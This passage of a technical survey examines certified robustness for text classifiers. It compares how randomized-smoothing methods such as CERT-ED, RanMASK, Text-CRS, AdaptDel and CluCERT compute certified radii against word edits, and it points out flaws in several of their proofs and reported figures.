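Write *p* for the deletion rate and *G* for the gap between the vote shares of the leading label and the runner-up. To be cautious, the method computes *G* from a lower bound on the first share and an upper bound on the second. After *r* substitutions, a share *p*^*r* of the copies of either text contains none of the differing words. The leading label can lose at most 1 − *p*^*r* of the vote and the runner-up can gain at most as much, so *G* has to exceed 2(1 − *p*^*r*). Solving for *r* gives the certified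 radius:

*r* = log(1 − *G*/2) / log *p*, rounded down.

Huang and colleagues prove that substitutions are the worst case within their bound, so the same radius covers any mix of *r* insertions, deletions and substitutions. Suppose the classifier receives the Norvik item and the bounds are 85 percent for business and 15 percent for science and technology. The gap is 0.70, and log 0.65 / log 0.9 is 4.09, so the radius is four edits of any kind. Those four could be the inserted "by", the dropped "small" and two further changes anywhere in the text.

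These radii may be smaller than necessary. For many smoothing methods, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the largest radius that the vote shares can support. *RS-Del* reports that this approach seemed infeasible for edit distance because the set of texts within a given number of edits has too complicated a shape, so its proof uses a simpler bound.

### The same vote, three different radii

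If the attacker can perform only some of the operations, the certificate can be larger. Huang and colleagues give a formula for every combination, and the seven combinations reduce to three cases. The last two columns of the table below assume a deletion rate of 90 percent:

| What the attacker may do | Radius before rounding down | Radius for a gap of 0.70 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
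| Substitute, with or without inserting and deleting | log(1 − *G*/2) / log *p* | 4 | 6 |
| Delete, or delete and insert | log(1/(1 + *G*)) / log *p* | 5 | 6 |
| Only insert | log(1 − *G*) / log *p* | 11 | none |

The operations are those that the attacker used to turn the original into the text that the classifier receives. The radius is large for an attacker who only inserts words because the original is the received text without the inserted words, so every copy of the original is also a possible copy of the received text. If the classifier labeled every possible copy of the received text as business, it would label every copy of the original as business too, however many words the attacker had added. When business has a narrower lead, the certificate has to allow for that lead coming from copies that contain inserted words. If the attacker inserted *r* words, a share 1 − *p*^*r* of the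 copies contains at least one of them, so the lead has to be larger than that share.

The defender can prove less when the attacker only deletes words. The classifier never sees the deleted words, so copies of the original that include them could get any label. The proof has to count all of those copies as votes against business, which limits the radius even when the vote on the received text is unanimous.

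Four, five and eleven are therefore all correct radii for the same text, classifier and vote. One paper may report eleven words and another four only because the first assumes a weaker attacker, so the larger radius does not necessarily mean a stronger classifier.

### The ceiling set by the noise rate

The gap between two vote shares can't be larger than 1. For the certificate against all three operations, the radius is therefore at most

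log(1/2) / log *p*.

Masking has nearly the same ceiling, with the masking rate in place of *p*. In both methods, more than half of the copies must contain no changed words, or the attacker could win the vote. One changed word is absent from a share *p* of the copies, and all *r* changed words are absent from about *p*^*r* of them. At a rate of 90 percent, *p*^*r* is 0.53 for six words and 0.48 for seven, so either method can certify at most six. At 95 percent the ceiling is 13. For masking, it is slightly lower on short texts, such as 11 for a text of 40 words, because every masked copy has the same number of visible words.

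The ceiling hardly depends on the length of the text. At a rate of 90 percent, it is six words for both the Norvik item and an article ten times as long.

Huang and colleagues certified five collections at several deletion rates. Besides AG News and IMDB, they used Spam-assassin (e-mails, for spam detection) and two collections for the detection of unreliable news, LUN and SatNews. The table compares their median certified radii with the ceiling:

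| Deletion rate | Ceiling | AG News | IMDB | SatNews | LUN | Spam-assassin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 19 | 25 |

At deletion rates of 60 and 70 percent, all five collections have a median of one edit, the highest the formula allows, although their texts and tasks differ widely. The medians of six for LUN and Spam-assassin at 90 percent are also the highest possible at that rate. At least half of the texts in both collections reached this limit, so the six reflects the chosen deletion rate and gives little information about how many more edits these classifiers could withstand.

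On Spam-assassin, raising the deletion rate from 90 to 95 percent increased the median certified radius from six edits to ten, and accuracy on unaltered texts stayed at 97.81 percent. The larger guarantee is real, because the higher rate produces a different smoothed classifier with a larger certified region. But the earlier limit of six came from a deletion rate that the experimenters chose and could raise without losing accuracy.

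A median at the ceiling also hides differences between classifiers. At a deletion rate of 90 percent, a radius of six requires a gap above 0.937, so a classifier that wins 97 percent of the copies against 3 percent gets the same radius as one that wins all of them. When Huang and colleagues ran RanMASK on LUN and Spam-assassin with 90 percent masking, its median radius was also six on both datasets. Both methods had reached the largest radius possible at that rate, so the tie can't show which has the more stable votes. The two radii also cover different edits, since RanMASK's covers only substitutions.

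On AG News, the vote limits the certified radius. The median radius is three at both 90 and 95 percent deletion, well below the ceilings of 6 and 13, and accuracy drops from 91.72 to 87.75 percent. At 95 percent deletion, a copy of a 40-word text keeps two words on average, and about 13 percent of the copies are empty. The average Spam-assassin e-mail has 228 words, so a copy keeps about 11. At 99 percent deletion, about two thirds of the copies of a 40-word text are empty. All empty copies are identical, so the base classifier gives them the same label, and this label wins the vote for almost every news item. Accuracy on AG News was then 25.05 percent, about what a classifier would get by always giving the same label, since the dataset has four equally common labels.

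## What does a radius in synonym ranks, position shifts or embedding distance mean in words?

RanMASK and CERT-ED count every replaced word as one change, whether "profits" becomes "earnings" or "goals". *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how far an edit moves the text. It argues that "excellent" is closer to "good" than "admirable" is, so random copies should contain "excellent" more often, whereas SAFER draws all synonyms in a set equally often. *Text-CRS* also aims to cover every word-level attack in one framework, including reordering, insertion and deletion.

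Text-CRS stores a text as a table with one row per word. Each row holds the word's vector, also called its embedding, from GloVe or from BERT. The table always has *n* rows, so the method fills up short texts with blank rows and cuts long ones. Every edit then changes the vectors, the order of the rows, or both. Each operation has its own random changes and its own unit:

| Attacker's operation | How the method makes its copies | What the radius limits |
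|---|---|---|
| Swap synonyms | Draws substitutes from a ranked list | Places moved down the lists |
| Reorder words | Shuffles rows | Positions moved |
| Delete words | Shuffles all rows and blanks some | Number of deleted words, and positions moved |
| Insert words | Shuffles all rows and adds Gaussian noise | Distance between vectors, and positions moved |

On AG News with BERT and the lowest noise level, certified accuracy was between 92.8 and 95.6 percent for all four operations. Zhang and colleagues don't state a minimum radius for these figures. A text with a reordering radius of 1.5 would therefore count as certified, although the smallest possible reordering, swapping two neighbouring words, has a distance of 2.

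### Synonym ranks

Text-CRS sorts the synonyms of each word by cosine similarity, measures each swap by the substitute's place on this list, and adds up the places for all swaps. If "earnings" is first on the list for "profits" and "proceeds" is fourth, the swaps count as 1 and 4. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a radius of 200 on a text of 50 words, which allows every word to be replaced with the fourth synonym on its list. The same radius also covers replacing ten words with the 20th synonym on their lists.

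When the method makes its copies, the chance of drawing a substitute falls by a factor of e^ε with each place down the list. The experiments set ε = 5/*s*, where *s* is the size of the list. In the example for "good", *s* is 5 and ε is 1. "Excellent" is first and "admirable" fourth, so the method draws "excellent" about 20 times as often as "admirable".

An attacker who moves words by *k* places in total can change the probability of any given copy by at most a factor of e^(ε*k*). Write *p*_A for the vote share of the leading label and *p*_B for that of the runner-up. The copies that did not vote for the leading label have a share of 1 − *p*_A, which can grow to at most e^(ε*k*) × (1 − *p*_A). The runner-up can reach at most e^(ε*k*) × *p*_B. The leading label therefore stays ahead as long as *k* is less than

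−(1/ε) × log(1 − *p*_A + *p*_B).

Text-CRS also computes a second bound, (1/2ε) × log(*p*_A/*p*_B), and uses the larger one. With vote shares of 99 and 1 percent, the first bound is larger. The next table gives the resulting radius for the three list sizes in the experiments. Its last column gives the largest radius the procedure can certify at the paper's 99.9 percent confidence level, which requires all 100,000 sampled copies to agree.

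| List size *s* | Radius at 99 to 1 percent | Radius if all sampled copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 89 |
| 100 | 78 | 178 |
| 250 | 196 | 444 |

The radius grows in proportion to the list's length because ε shrinks as the list gets longer. With votes at 99 to 1 percent, it is always 78 percent of the list's length, which is too small to cover moving even one word to the bottom of its list. Lists of 50 or 100 words cannot give the radius of 200 in the example. A longer list gives a larger certified region if the votes stay as lopsided, but it also puts more distant words into the copies. On IMDB with BERT, certified accuracy fell from 89.6 percent with lists of 50 words to 78.8 percent with lists of 250.

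The proof seems to need a further condition, because it assumes that changing "profits" to its fourth synonym shifts the random draws by four places along the list of "profits". But a classifier that receives "proceeds" draws from the list of "proceeds", which has its own members in its own order. If that list contains a word missing from the list of "profits", some copies of the altered text can never arise from the original, and no factor e^(ε*k*) limits their share. SAFER avoids this by measuring how much the two words' sets overlap.

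### Position shifts

The size of a reordering is the number of positions each word moves, added up over all words. Swapping two neighbouring words gives a size of 2, because both words move by one. Moving the first word of an *n*-word text to the end gives 2(*n* − 1), because that word moves *n* − 1 positions and each of the others moves by one. For the 40-word Norvik item, this is 78.

Text-CRS shuffles the rows within groups, and a parameter λ sets how far they can move. The radius is

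λ × (*p*_A − *p*_B),

so it cannot exceed λ. Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of λ when they shuffle the whole text. Their theorems for insertion and deletion set it to *n*, but their list of experimental settings implies *n*/2. With vote shares of 99 and 1 percent and a table of 40 rows, the radius is 39.2 under the first reading and 19.6 under the second. A radius of 39.2 covers 19 separate swaps of neighbours, or one word that moves 19 places. Under either reading, it falls short of the 78 needed to move the first word to the end.

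The proof treats each word's position as a number and adds independent random noise to it. Shuffling does not move words independently, because two words can never land in the same position. It is therefore doubtful whether the formula holds when the method shuffles only within small groups.

For a shuffle of the whole text, the formula is far too conservative. Any reordering of the Norvik item contains the same 40 words, and a complete shuffle makes every order of them equally likely. The original and the reordered text therefore have the same distribution of random copies, so no reordering can change the vote. As with the closed synonym groups in SAFER, the smoothed classifier has to give both versions the same label, even for "the carmaker sued the port" and "the port sued the carmaker". This hardly matters for the tasks in the experiments, where certified accuracy with BERT under the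 heaviest shuffling was 94.4 percent on AG News and 91.8 percent on IMDB.

### Deleted words

The deletion radius is the only one of the four that counts words directly. Text-CRS makes its copies by blanking each word with a probability *p* of 30, 50 or 70 percent. The radius is the largest number of deletions δ for which

*C*(*z*, δ) ≤ *p*_A/*p*_B,

where *C*(*z*, δ) is again the number of ways to choose δ things from *z*. The theorem defines *z* as the largest number of blanked words whose probability is at most *p*_B. Blanking every word of an ordinary text is extremely unlikely, so read literally, *z* is simply *n*.

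With 40 rows and vote shares of 99 and 1 percent, the ratio on the right is 99. One deletion passes because there are only 40 ways to choose one word from 40, which is below 99. There are 780 ways to choose two, so two deletions fail and would need a vote share of about 99.9 percent to pass.

A more direct argument gives a larger radius from the same vote. Every copy of the shortened text is also a possible copy of the original, one in which the deleted words happen to be blank. At *p* = 50 percent, five given words are all blank in about 3.1 percent of the copies of the original. Even if the opposing 1 percent of votes all came from these copies, they would make up only 32 percent of the vote on the shortened text. With six deleted words they could make up 64 percent, a majority, so the vote supports a radius of five. CERT-ED's large radius for an attacker who only inserts words comes from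 the same argument, with the roles of the two texts swapped.

### CERT-ED's objection

Deletions and insertions also move the remaining words. To delete a word, Text-CRS blanks its row and moves the blank row to the end of the table. To insert one, it overwrites the last row with the new vector and moves that row to the insertion point. The certificate covers the edit only if both the change in the vectors and the total shift in positions stay within their radii.

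In an appendix to *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues work out what this means for an attacker who can edit anywhere. The worst edits are at the front of a text that fills the whole table. Deleting or inserting *r* words there produces 2*r*(*n* − *r*) position shifts, if *r* is at most half of *n*. A single edit produces 2(*n* − 1), but the radius for position shifts is at most *n*, even when the vote is unanimous, so it can cover that edit only if *n* is at most 2. Huang and colleagues conclude that for longer texts the edit-distance certificate is vacuous, meaning its radius is zero. They left Text-CRS out of their experiments for this reason. Zhang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

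The objection is correct for the certificate as Zhang and colleagues state it, but only when the edit is near the front of the text. An insertion or deletion at position *j* counts as 2(*n* − *j*) shifts, so a certificate with a radius close to *n* can cover edits in the second half, though this is of little use against an attacker who can choose where to edit.

The calculation also assumes that the table has no blank rows. Suppose the Norvik item is in a table of 256 rows, 216 of them blank. If an attacker deletes the first word, the blank only has to move to position 40, because the order of identical blank rows makes no difference. This takes 78 shifts, well within the largest possible radius of 256, or of 128 under the stricter reading of λ. The worst case therefore applies to texts that fill most of their table, which long reviews are more likely to do.

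Text-CRS's own method supports a stronger reply. For insertions and deletions, it shuffles the whole table, so the original order of the rows has no effect on the vote. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that the guarantees for shifts and for vectors hold jointly. The same proof makes the limit on position shifts unnecessary. Without that limit, a valid deletion radius would apply to words anywhere in the text, and an insertion would only have to satisfy the limit on embedding distance.

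### From embedding distance to a number of words

To certify insertions, Text-CRS adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the table, then uses Cohen and colleagues' formula for images. If an attacker moves the table a certain distance in one direction, only the noise along that direction matters, because the noisy copies of the original and altered texts have the same distribution in all other directions. In the worst case, the base classifier's label changes from "business" to another label at a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction.

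If business wins 99 percent of the copies, the boundary is 2.33σ away from the original, because 99 percent of a normal distribution lies below a point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. An attacker who moves the table by this distance puts it exactly on the boundary, where business gets half of the vote. The radius is therefore 2.33σ. The general formula is

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)),

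where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, for example 0.99 into 2.33 and 0.01 into −2.33.

If each changed word moves its own row by a distance *D*, then *m* changed words move the table by *D*√*m*, because straight-line distances in separate rows add up as squares. A radius *R* therefore covers (*R*/*D*)² words, rounded down:

| Distance *D* per changed word | Words covered at radius 2.33 (σ = 1) | Words covered at radius 4.65 (σ = 2) |
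|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 86 |
| 1 | 5 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 3 |

Doubling the radius roughly quadruples the number of words that can be swapped. The distance per word matters just as much, so a radius of 2.33 can cover 21 swaps between near neighbours or none between distant words. Zhang and colleagues describe the amount of radius used as the plain sum of the distances. This is safe but stricter than the theorem, since a radius of 2.33 would then cover only two swaps at *D* = 1.

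The scale of the vectors is also arbitrary. Suppose a developer multiplies every word vector by 10 and changes the classifier's first layer to divide its input by 10. The classifier still gives the same answers. If the developer also multiplies σ by 10, the vote shares stay the same, but the radius rises from 2.33 to 23.3. The distances between words have grown by the same factor, so the certificate still covers five word changes that each moved a vector by 1 before the scaling. Readers therefore can't translate an embedding radius into word changes unless the paper also reports how far apart the word vectors are.

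### How far apart the word vectors are

Zhang and colleagues measured the distances from 65,713 words to their nearest neighbours. In GloVe, a radius of 0.2 covers about 7 percent of the possible replacements of a word with one of its three nearest neighbours. In BERT's embeddings, a radius of 2 covers about 53 percent of replacements with one of the five nearest neighbours, and about 11 percent of those with one of the 50 nearest.

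These shares apply to a single change. If four words change by equal distances, each may move by only half the radius. The distances between neighbours can also understate the distance for an insertion. Suppose the Norvik item fills a table of 40 rows and an attacker inserts "by" after "rose". The last word, "spring", drops out of the table, and the distance that counts is the one between "by" and "spring", which need not be close neighbours. If the table has a blank row, that distance is instead the length of the vector for "by", because a blank row contains only zeros.

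Huang and colleagues therefore use the largest distance between any two words in the vocabulary. They find that the insertion radii in *Text-CRS* are smaller than this distance, so the certificate does not cover every one-word insertion. This part of their objection holds even if the limit on position shifts is unnecessary.

A larger σ gives a larger radius but makes the words harder to recognise. With σ = 1.5 on IMDB, training BERT failed and its accuracy was 50 percent, no better than guessing between two labels. Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy to 84 percent by starting from a model they had already trained with light noise.

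They also report certified accuracy under attack, which is 79.4 percent on AG News for BAE-Insert, an attack that inserts words proposed by BERT. To measure this, they took altered texts that had fooled an undefended classifier and counted how many the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certificate. Such a certificate covers the original text only if the attack moved it by less than the radius, and the procedure they describe does not check this. The 79.4 percent shows that the classifier handled these attacks well, but not that its certificates guaranteed beforehand that the attacks would fail.

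### How CISS gets back to words, and why RSMI does not

CISS, by Zhao and colleagues, gives its radius in vector space and not in words, which Zhang and colleagues criticise. CISS needs the radius only to check a fixed list of synonym swaps. It uses interval bounds to compute how far any combination of listed swaps can move each number in the vector that a small network, the encoder, makes from the text. If swaps can move one number by at most 0.3, another by at most 0.4 and the rest not at all, the vector of every permitted text is within √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 of the original vector. A Gaussian radius of 0.6 then certifies every combination of listed swaps. A radius of 0.45 is smaller than that distance, so it certifies nothing that CISS can express in words.

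Training pushes the first distance below the second. Zhao and colleagues report that they do not have to tune σ, because the encoder adapts to it during training. It can do so by spreading its vectors out or drawing them together. The scale is therefore arbitrary, and comparing the radius of 0.6 with another encoder's would be pointless. Only the yes-or-no result for the synonym list has meaning outside the model.

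RSMI, the method in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023), has no such link to a set of texts. It adds Gaussian noise at several layers of the network and masks the words that most influence the prediction. Its theorem guarantees that the label stays the same within a certain straight-line distance of the original word vectors. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that an attacked text may lie outside this distance, so they rely on experiments to support the method.

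On IMDB, the TextFooler attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary RoBERTa model from 93.1 to 0.5 percent, while the same model with RSMI was still 73.4 percent accurate under the attack. But the theorem does not certify this accuracy for any number of changed words. Masking adds a further difficulty, because RSMI chooses which words to mask based on the text it receives, so changing one word may also change which other words it masks.

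### Regions that contain few texts

For images, nearly every point near an original is another image. A ball of word vectors consists almost entirely of points that correspond to no text. Suppose every word in the Norvik item has exactly one neighbour, at a distance of 1.2, and all other words are much further away:

| Radius | Swaps covered | Texts in the region, including the original |
|---|---|---|
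| 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 41 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 821 |

At a radius of 1.0, the certificate covers infinitely many tables of numbers, but the only text among them is the original. Certified accuracy at that radius could therefore be 90 percent even if no text is protected against even one edit.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. They study methods that represent a whole sentence as one vector and then prove, without random copies, that a network gives the same label throughout a region around that vector. Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in such a region belong to valid sentences. In their experiments, smaller regions were easier to certify but contained fewer sentences that the system might receive later. A high certification rate can therefore mean that the regions are too small to be useful.

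The gap can also cause the opposite problem, where a region contains a text that should get a different label. Casadio and colleagues describe a chatbot that must recognise when users ask whether it is human. In one such question, the user says they like to chat to a human and asks whether the chatbot is one. A language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If both sentences lie in the same certified region, the certificate guarantees that the second will be wrongly classified as asking whether the chatbot is human.

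When one vector represents a whole sentence, it is hard to find out which sentences a region contains, because there is no way to compute a sentence from its vector. When each word has its own vector, as in Text-CRS, one can look up which words lie within a given distance and count the texts, as in the table above. Casadio and colleagues propose building the region from text instead. They generate many variants of a sentence, turn them into vectors and enclose these in a box, rotated to fit more closely. Such boxes were easier to certify than balls and more likely to contain new variants of the sentence, partly because of their better size and partly because of their better shape. Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting how many sentences of the wrong class fall inside the regions along with the share of regions certified.

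Methods that delete words avoid the gap because they certify sets of texts directly. *AdaptDel*, by Huang and colleagues, notes that deletion cannot be expressed as adding noise to an input, so the Gaussian formula does not apply. The paper also mentions a method that certifies edit distance without smoothing, by limiting how quickly a network's output can change with its input. That method works only for convolutional networks, and its guarantees are much smaller than those from smoothing.

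## Does dividing by text length make radii comparable?

Replacing five words changes half of a ten-word sentence but only 1 percent of a 500-word review. Some papers therefore report the radius as a share of the text. Zeng and colleagues define a text's certified rate as its certified radius divided by its number of words. For the 40-word Norvik item, a radius of four words gives a certified rate of 10 percent.

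RanMASK's reported median certified rate on AG News was 11.4 percent with 90 percent masking. On SST-2, the median was 8 percent with 70 percent masking and 10 percent with 80 percent masking. These rates are probably too high, because the printed procedure likely returns one word too many. The AG News rate corresponds to 5 words out of 44, and removing the extra word would lower it to 4 out of 44, or 9.1 percent. The SST-2 rates correspond to 2 words out of 25 and 2 out of 20, so they would fall by half, to about 4 and 5 percent.

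The results for light masking fit this explanation. The median rate on SST-2 was 5.26 percent, or one word in 19, at masking rates of 20, 30 and 40 percent. No vote can certify even one change at these masking rates, so the true rate is zero. But if the procedure adds a word, nearly every correctly classified sentence gets a radius of one and a certified rate of one divided by its length. The 5.26 percent would then reflect the length of the sentences, not the classifier.

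### The share falls as texts grow

Dividing CERT-ED's median radii by the average text length gives a rough comparison across collections. The shares below are arithmetic on averages and not median certified rates, which would require the length and radius of every text. The deletion rate is 90 percent, so the ceiling is six words:

| Collection | Average words | Median radius | Share of the text | Share at the ceiling of six words |
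|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 6 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| IMDB | 231 | 2 | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| LUN | 270 | 6 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| SatNews | 385 | 5 | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With 95 percent deletion, the SatNews median rises to eight words, or 2.1 percent.

AG News ranks fourth by radius but first by radius as a share of text length, because its texts are short. At a fixed noise rate, the ceiling on the radius is a fixed number of words, so the largest possible share falls as texts get longer. The median radii on Spam-assassin and LUN reach the ceiling, but their shares are about a third of the AG News share, even though the AG News median is only half of the ceiling.

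### How few words the classifier may see

To certify the same share of a long text as of a short one, the method has to delete more. Suppose the certificate should cover changes to a share *f* of a text with *n* words, and deletion leaves *k* words on average. The deletion rate is then 1 − *k*/*n*, and the attacker changes *fn* words. More than half of the copies must contain none of them:

(1 − *k*/*n*)^(*fn*) > 1/2.

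For long texts, the left side is close to e^(−*fk*). The length drops out, and the condition becomes

*k* < 0.69/*f*,

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. For masking, (1 − *f*)^*k* has to exceed one half, which gives slightly lower limits:

| Share to certify | Words left on average (deletion) | Words visible (masking) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 68 |
| 5% | 14 | 13 |
| 10% | 7 | 6 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 3 |
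| 30% | 2.3 | 1 |

To withstand changes to 10 percent of a text, a classifier must therefore recognise the label from about seven words, whether the text has 100 words or 10,000. For 30 percent, it must do so from about two. These limits assume a unanimous vote. If the vote is 85 to 15 percent, the constant drops from 0.69 to 0.43, which leaves about four words for changes to 10 percent of the text.

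Topic classification can work under these conditions because words about the topic usually occur throughout a text. Almost any copy of the Norvik item that shows "carmaker", "profits" or "shares" points to business. Sentiment often depends on one or two words. Zeng and colleagues say this is why training failed on SST-2 at 90 percent masking, since most copies then hide every word that expresses an opinion.

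Certifying changes to 10 percent of a 20-word sentence, or two words, requires masking all but at most five words in each copy. About 55 percent of the copies then miss any given pair of words. The proof relies on this when an attacker has changed the pair, but it also means that about 55 percent of the copies miss the two words that carry the sentiment. The base classifier has to label most of those copies correctly from the other words they show.

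### Letting a language model fill the gaps

*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents SelfDenoise, a method meant to help the classifier by guessing the hidden words. It masks random words as RanMASK does, then has a large language model, Alpaca, complete the text and then label it. This needs no further training. The proof for masking still applies because the guesses depend only on the visible words and so count as part of the base classifier. For the same reason, they can't raise the limits in the table above.

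In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, a later version of this work, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) stop filling the gaps once the masking rate reaches about 60 percent. With so few words left, the model's guesses may change the meaning, so the method removes the mask symbols instead. At masking rates up to 60 percent, a certificate can cover at most one changed word. So if the experiments switched to removal at that point, every certificate for two or more words came from copies whose gaps the model had not filled.

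Both papers state the limit as a percentage of text length. The certificate covers every text that differs from the original in at most *dL* positions, where *L* is the length and *d* runs from 1 to 10 percent. At *d* = 5 percent, SelfDenoise improved on RanMASK's certified accuracy by 11.5 percent on SST-2 and 26.3 percent on AG News. These are probably relative gains, not percentage points, because Zhang and colleagues also describe a rise in accuracy under attack from 57.0 to 64.5 percent as a 13.2 percent improvement.

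An attacker can't change a fraction of a word, which matters in short texts. Read literally, the limit allows this many changes:

| Words in the text | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Five percent of a 19-word sentence is 0.95 words, which rounds down to zero, so the certificate covers only the original sentence. If the 5.26 percent reported for RanMASK reflects sentence length, at least half of the SST-2 sentences have 19 words or fewer, and the comparison at 5 percent would largely measure accuracy on unaltered sentences. Rounding up would instead turn 1 percent of a 19-word sentence into a whole word, which is more than 5 percent of the sentence. Under either rule, a single point on the curve combines texts that have to withstand different numbers of changes.

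### Tying the deletion rate to the length

Zhang and colleagues suggest trying several masking rates for a given text and share of edited words. This is safe if the developer uses the trials to choose one rate for all texts. If the rate depends on the text, an edit can change it, and the usual proof fails because it assumes the same rate for the original and edited texts.

AdaptDel, the method by Huang and colleagues, has a proof for rates that depend on length. In the experiments, the deletion rate for a text of *n* words is

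the larger of *p* and 1 − *k*/*n*,

where *p* is a minimum rate and *k* is the number of words that this rate would leave in a text of average length. For IMDB with a minimum of 90 percent, *k* is 23. Reviews of more than 230 words then keep 23 words on average, however long they are. Shorter reviews stay at 90 percent, because leaving 23 words in a 40-word review would mean a deletion rate of 42.5 percent, at which no vote can certify a change.

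Substitutions leave the length and therefore the rate unchanged, so the earlier ceiling formula still applies to them:

| Words in the review | Ceiling at a fixed 90% | Share | AdaptDel's rate | Ceiling | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 6 | 5.2% | 90% | 6 | 5.2% |
| 230 | 6 | 2.6% | 90% | 6 | 2.6% |
| 460 | 6 | 1.3% | 95% | 13 | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% | 97.7% | 29 | 2.9% |

Above the average length, AdaptDel thus replaces a ceiling of six words with one of roughly 3 percent of the text.

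Insertions and deletions require the new proof. If an attacker adds ten words to a review of 460 words, the deletion rate rises from 95.0 to 95.1 percent. The two texts can still produce many of the same copies, but with slightly different probabilities. For a copy made only of words that both texts share, the ratio of the two probabilities depends on how many words the copy keeps. The proof assumes the worst base classifier consistent with the vote, one that votes for the leading label on the copies whose probability drops most. This gives a lower bound on that label's new vote share, and a similar argument gives an upper bound on the runner-up's.

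These bounds depend only on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions the attacker made, so for five edits there are 21 combinations to check. The procedure increases the number of edits until one combination fails, and is meant to return the last number that passed. As printed, it returns the number that failed, the same error as in RanMASK. The experiments apparently used the correct version, because the mean radius on IMDB with a minimum rate of 50 percent was 0.34. With the error, nearly every correctly classified review would have had a radius of at least one.

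Huang and colleagues compared AdaptDel with CERT-ED on four collections, including Yelp reviews with five possible ratings. They also tested AdaptDel+, which groups texts by length and searches for the best number of remaining words in each group. The table gives mean certified radii, with misclassified texts counted as zero:

| Collection | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, minimum 90% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
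| Yelp | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| Spam-assassin | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| LUN | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

AdaptDel increases the mean radius by 14 to 32 percent and lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 points. On Yelp and IMDB, the clear gains are in the longest quarter of the texts, which is expected because AdaptDel treats most shorter texts the same way CERT-ED does.

The paper also reports a larger gain, an average improvement of over 50 percent in the mean certified radius, but this average depends on Spam-assassin and LUN, where AdaptDel+ more than doubled the radius. AdaptDel+ can delete far more than 90 percent of a text, while CERT-ED was limited to 90 percent. On Spam-assassin, plain AdaptDel with a minimum rate of 95 percent reached a mean radius of 11.58 and was slightly more accurate than AdaptDel+, so most of the doubling there seems to come from heavier deletion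 rather than from searching for the best setting in each length group.

The same experiments measure how well each task tolerates having few words left. In the next table, the number of words is the average that remains in texts of at least average length:

| Collection | Words left, minimum 50% | Accuracy | Words left, minimum 95% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 65 | 67.89% | 6 | 48.40% |
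| IMDB | 115 | 94.64% | 11 | 85.25% |
| Spam-assassin | 115 | 98.15% | 11 | 97.69% |
| LUN | 135 | 99.32% | 13 | 96.19% |

A classifier can nearly always recognise spam from eleven words, but its accuracy on film reviews falls by more than nine points. By the limit derived above, a classifier that sees eleven words can be certified against edits to at most about 6 percent of a long text. Spam detection could probably be certified for a larger share, but accuracy on the five-way Yelp ratings already falls by almost 20 points with six words.

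### A radius for a shortened text

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shortens the text before certifying it. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of them and computes the radius on the shortened text. Shortening also affects the certified rate, since a radius of three words is 15 percent of a text shortened to 20 words but 7.5 percent of a 40-word original.

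The attacker edits the original, however, and an edit can alter which words the model keeps. Suppose it reduces the Norvik item to six words:

> shares carmaker company quarterly profits factory

The attacker now replaces "spring", which the model had dropped, with "striker". If the model ranks "striker" among the six most important words and drops "shares", the result is:

> carmaker company quarterly profits factory striker

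One changed word in the original has changed all six positions in the shortened text, so a radius of three for the shortened text doesn't cover this edit. The theorem would apply to the original only with a limit on how much one edit can change the selection, and the proof doesn't establish one.

One repair is to make random copies of the full text first and then shorten each copy, so that the shortening becomes part of the base classifier. Another is to take each word's importance from a fixed table, so that replacing one word would remove at most one word from the selection and add at most one. An edit-distance certificate for four edits to the shortened text would then cover two substitutions in the original. This limit doesn't hold when a language model ranks words in context, because one new word can change the rank of all the others.

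CluCERT also has a problem with how it fills the masked positions. The proof assumes that two texts give the same copy whenever the mask hides every word in which they differ. This is true for SelfDenoise, which guesses the hidden words from the visible ones. CluCERT instead inserts synonyms of the hidden words, taken mainly from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. If an attacker changes "profits" to "goals" and the mask hides that word, the original may yield a copy with "earnings" and the altered text one with "targets". The certificate relies on these copies being identical.

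The method also groups the filled-in copies by meaning and counts only the votes from the largest group. Wang and colleagues prove that this enlarges the radius if it raises the leading label's share, but they keep the bound on the attacker's influence from before the grouping. Suppose the largest group contains 600 of 1,000 copies and the attacker can affect 200 copies. All 200 may be in that group, which would give the attacker a third of the vote instead of a fifth. The edit may also change which group is the largest.

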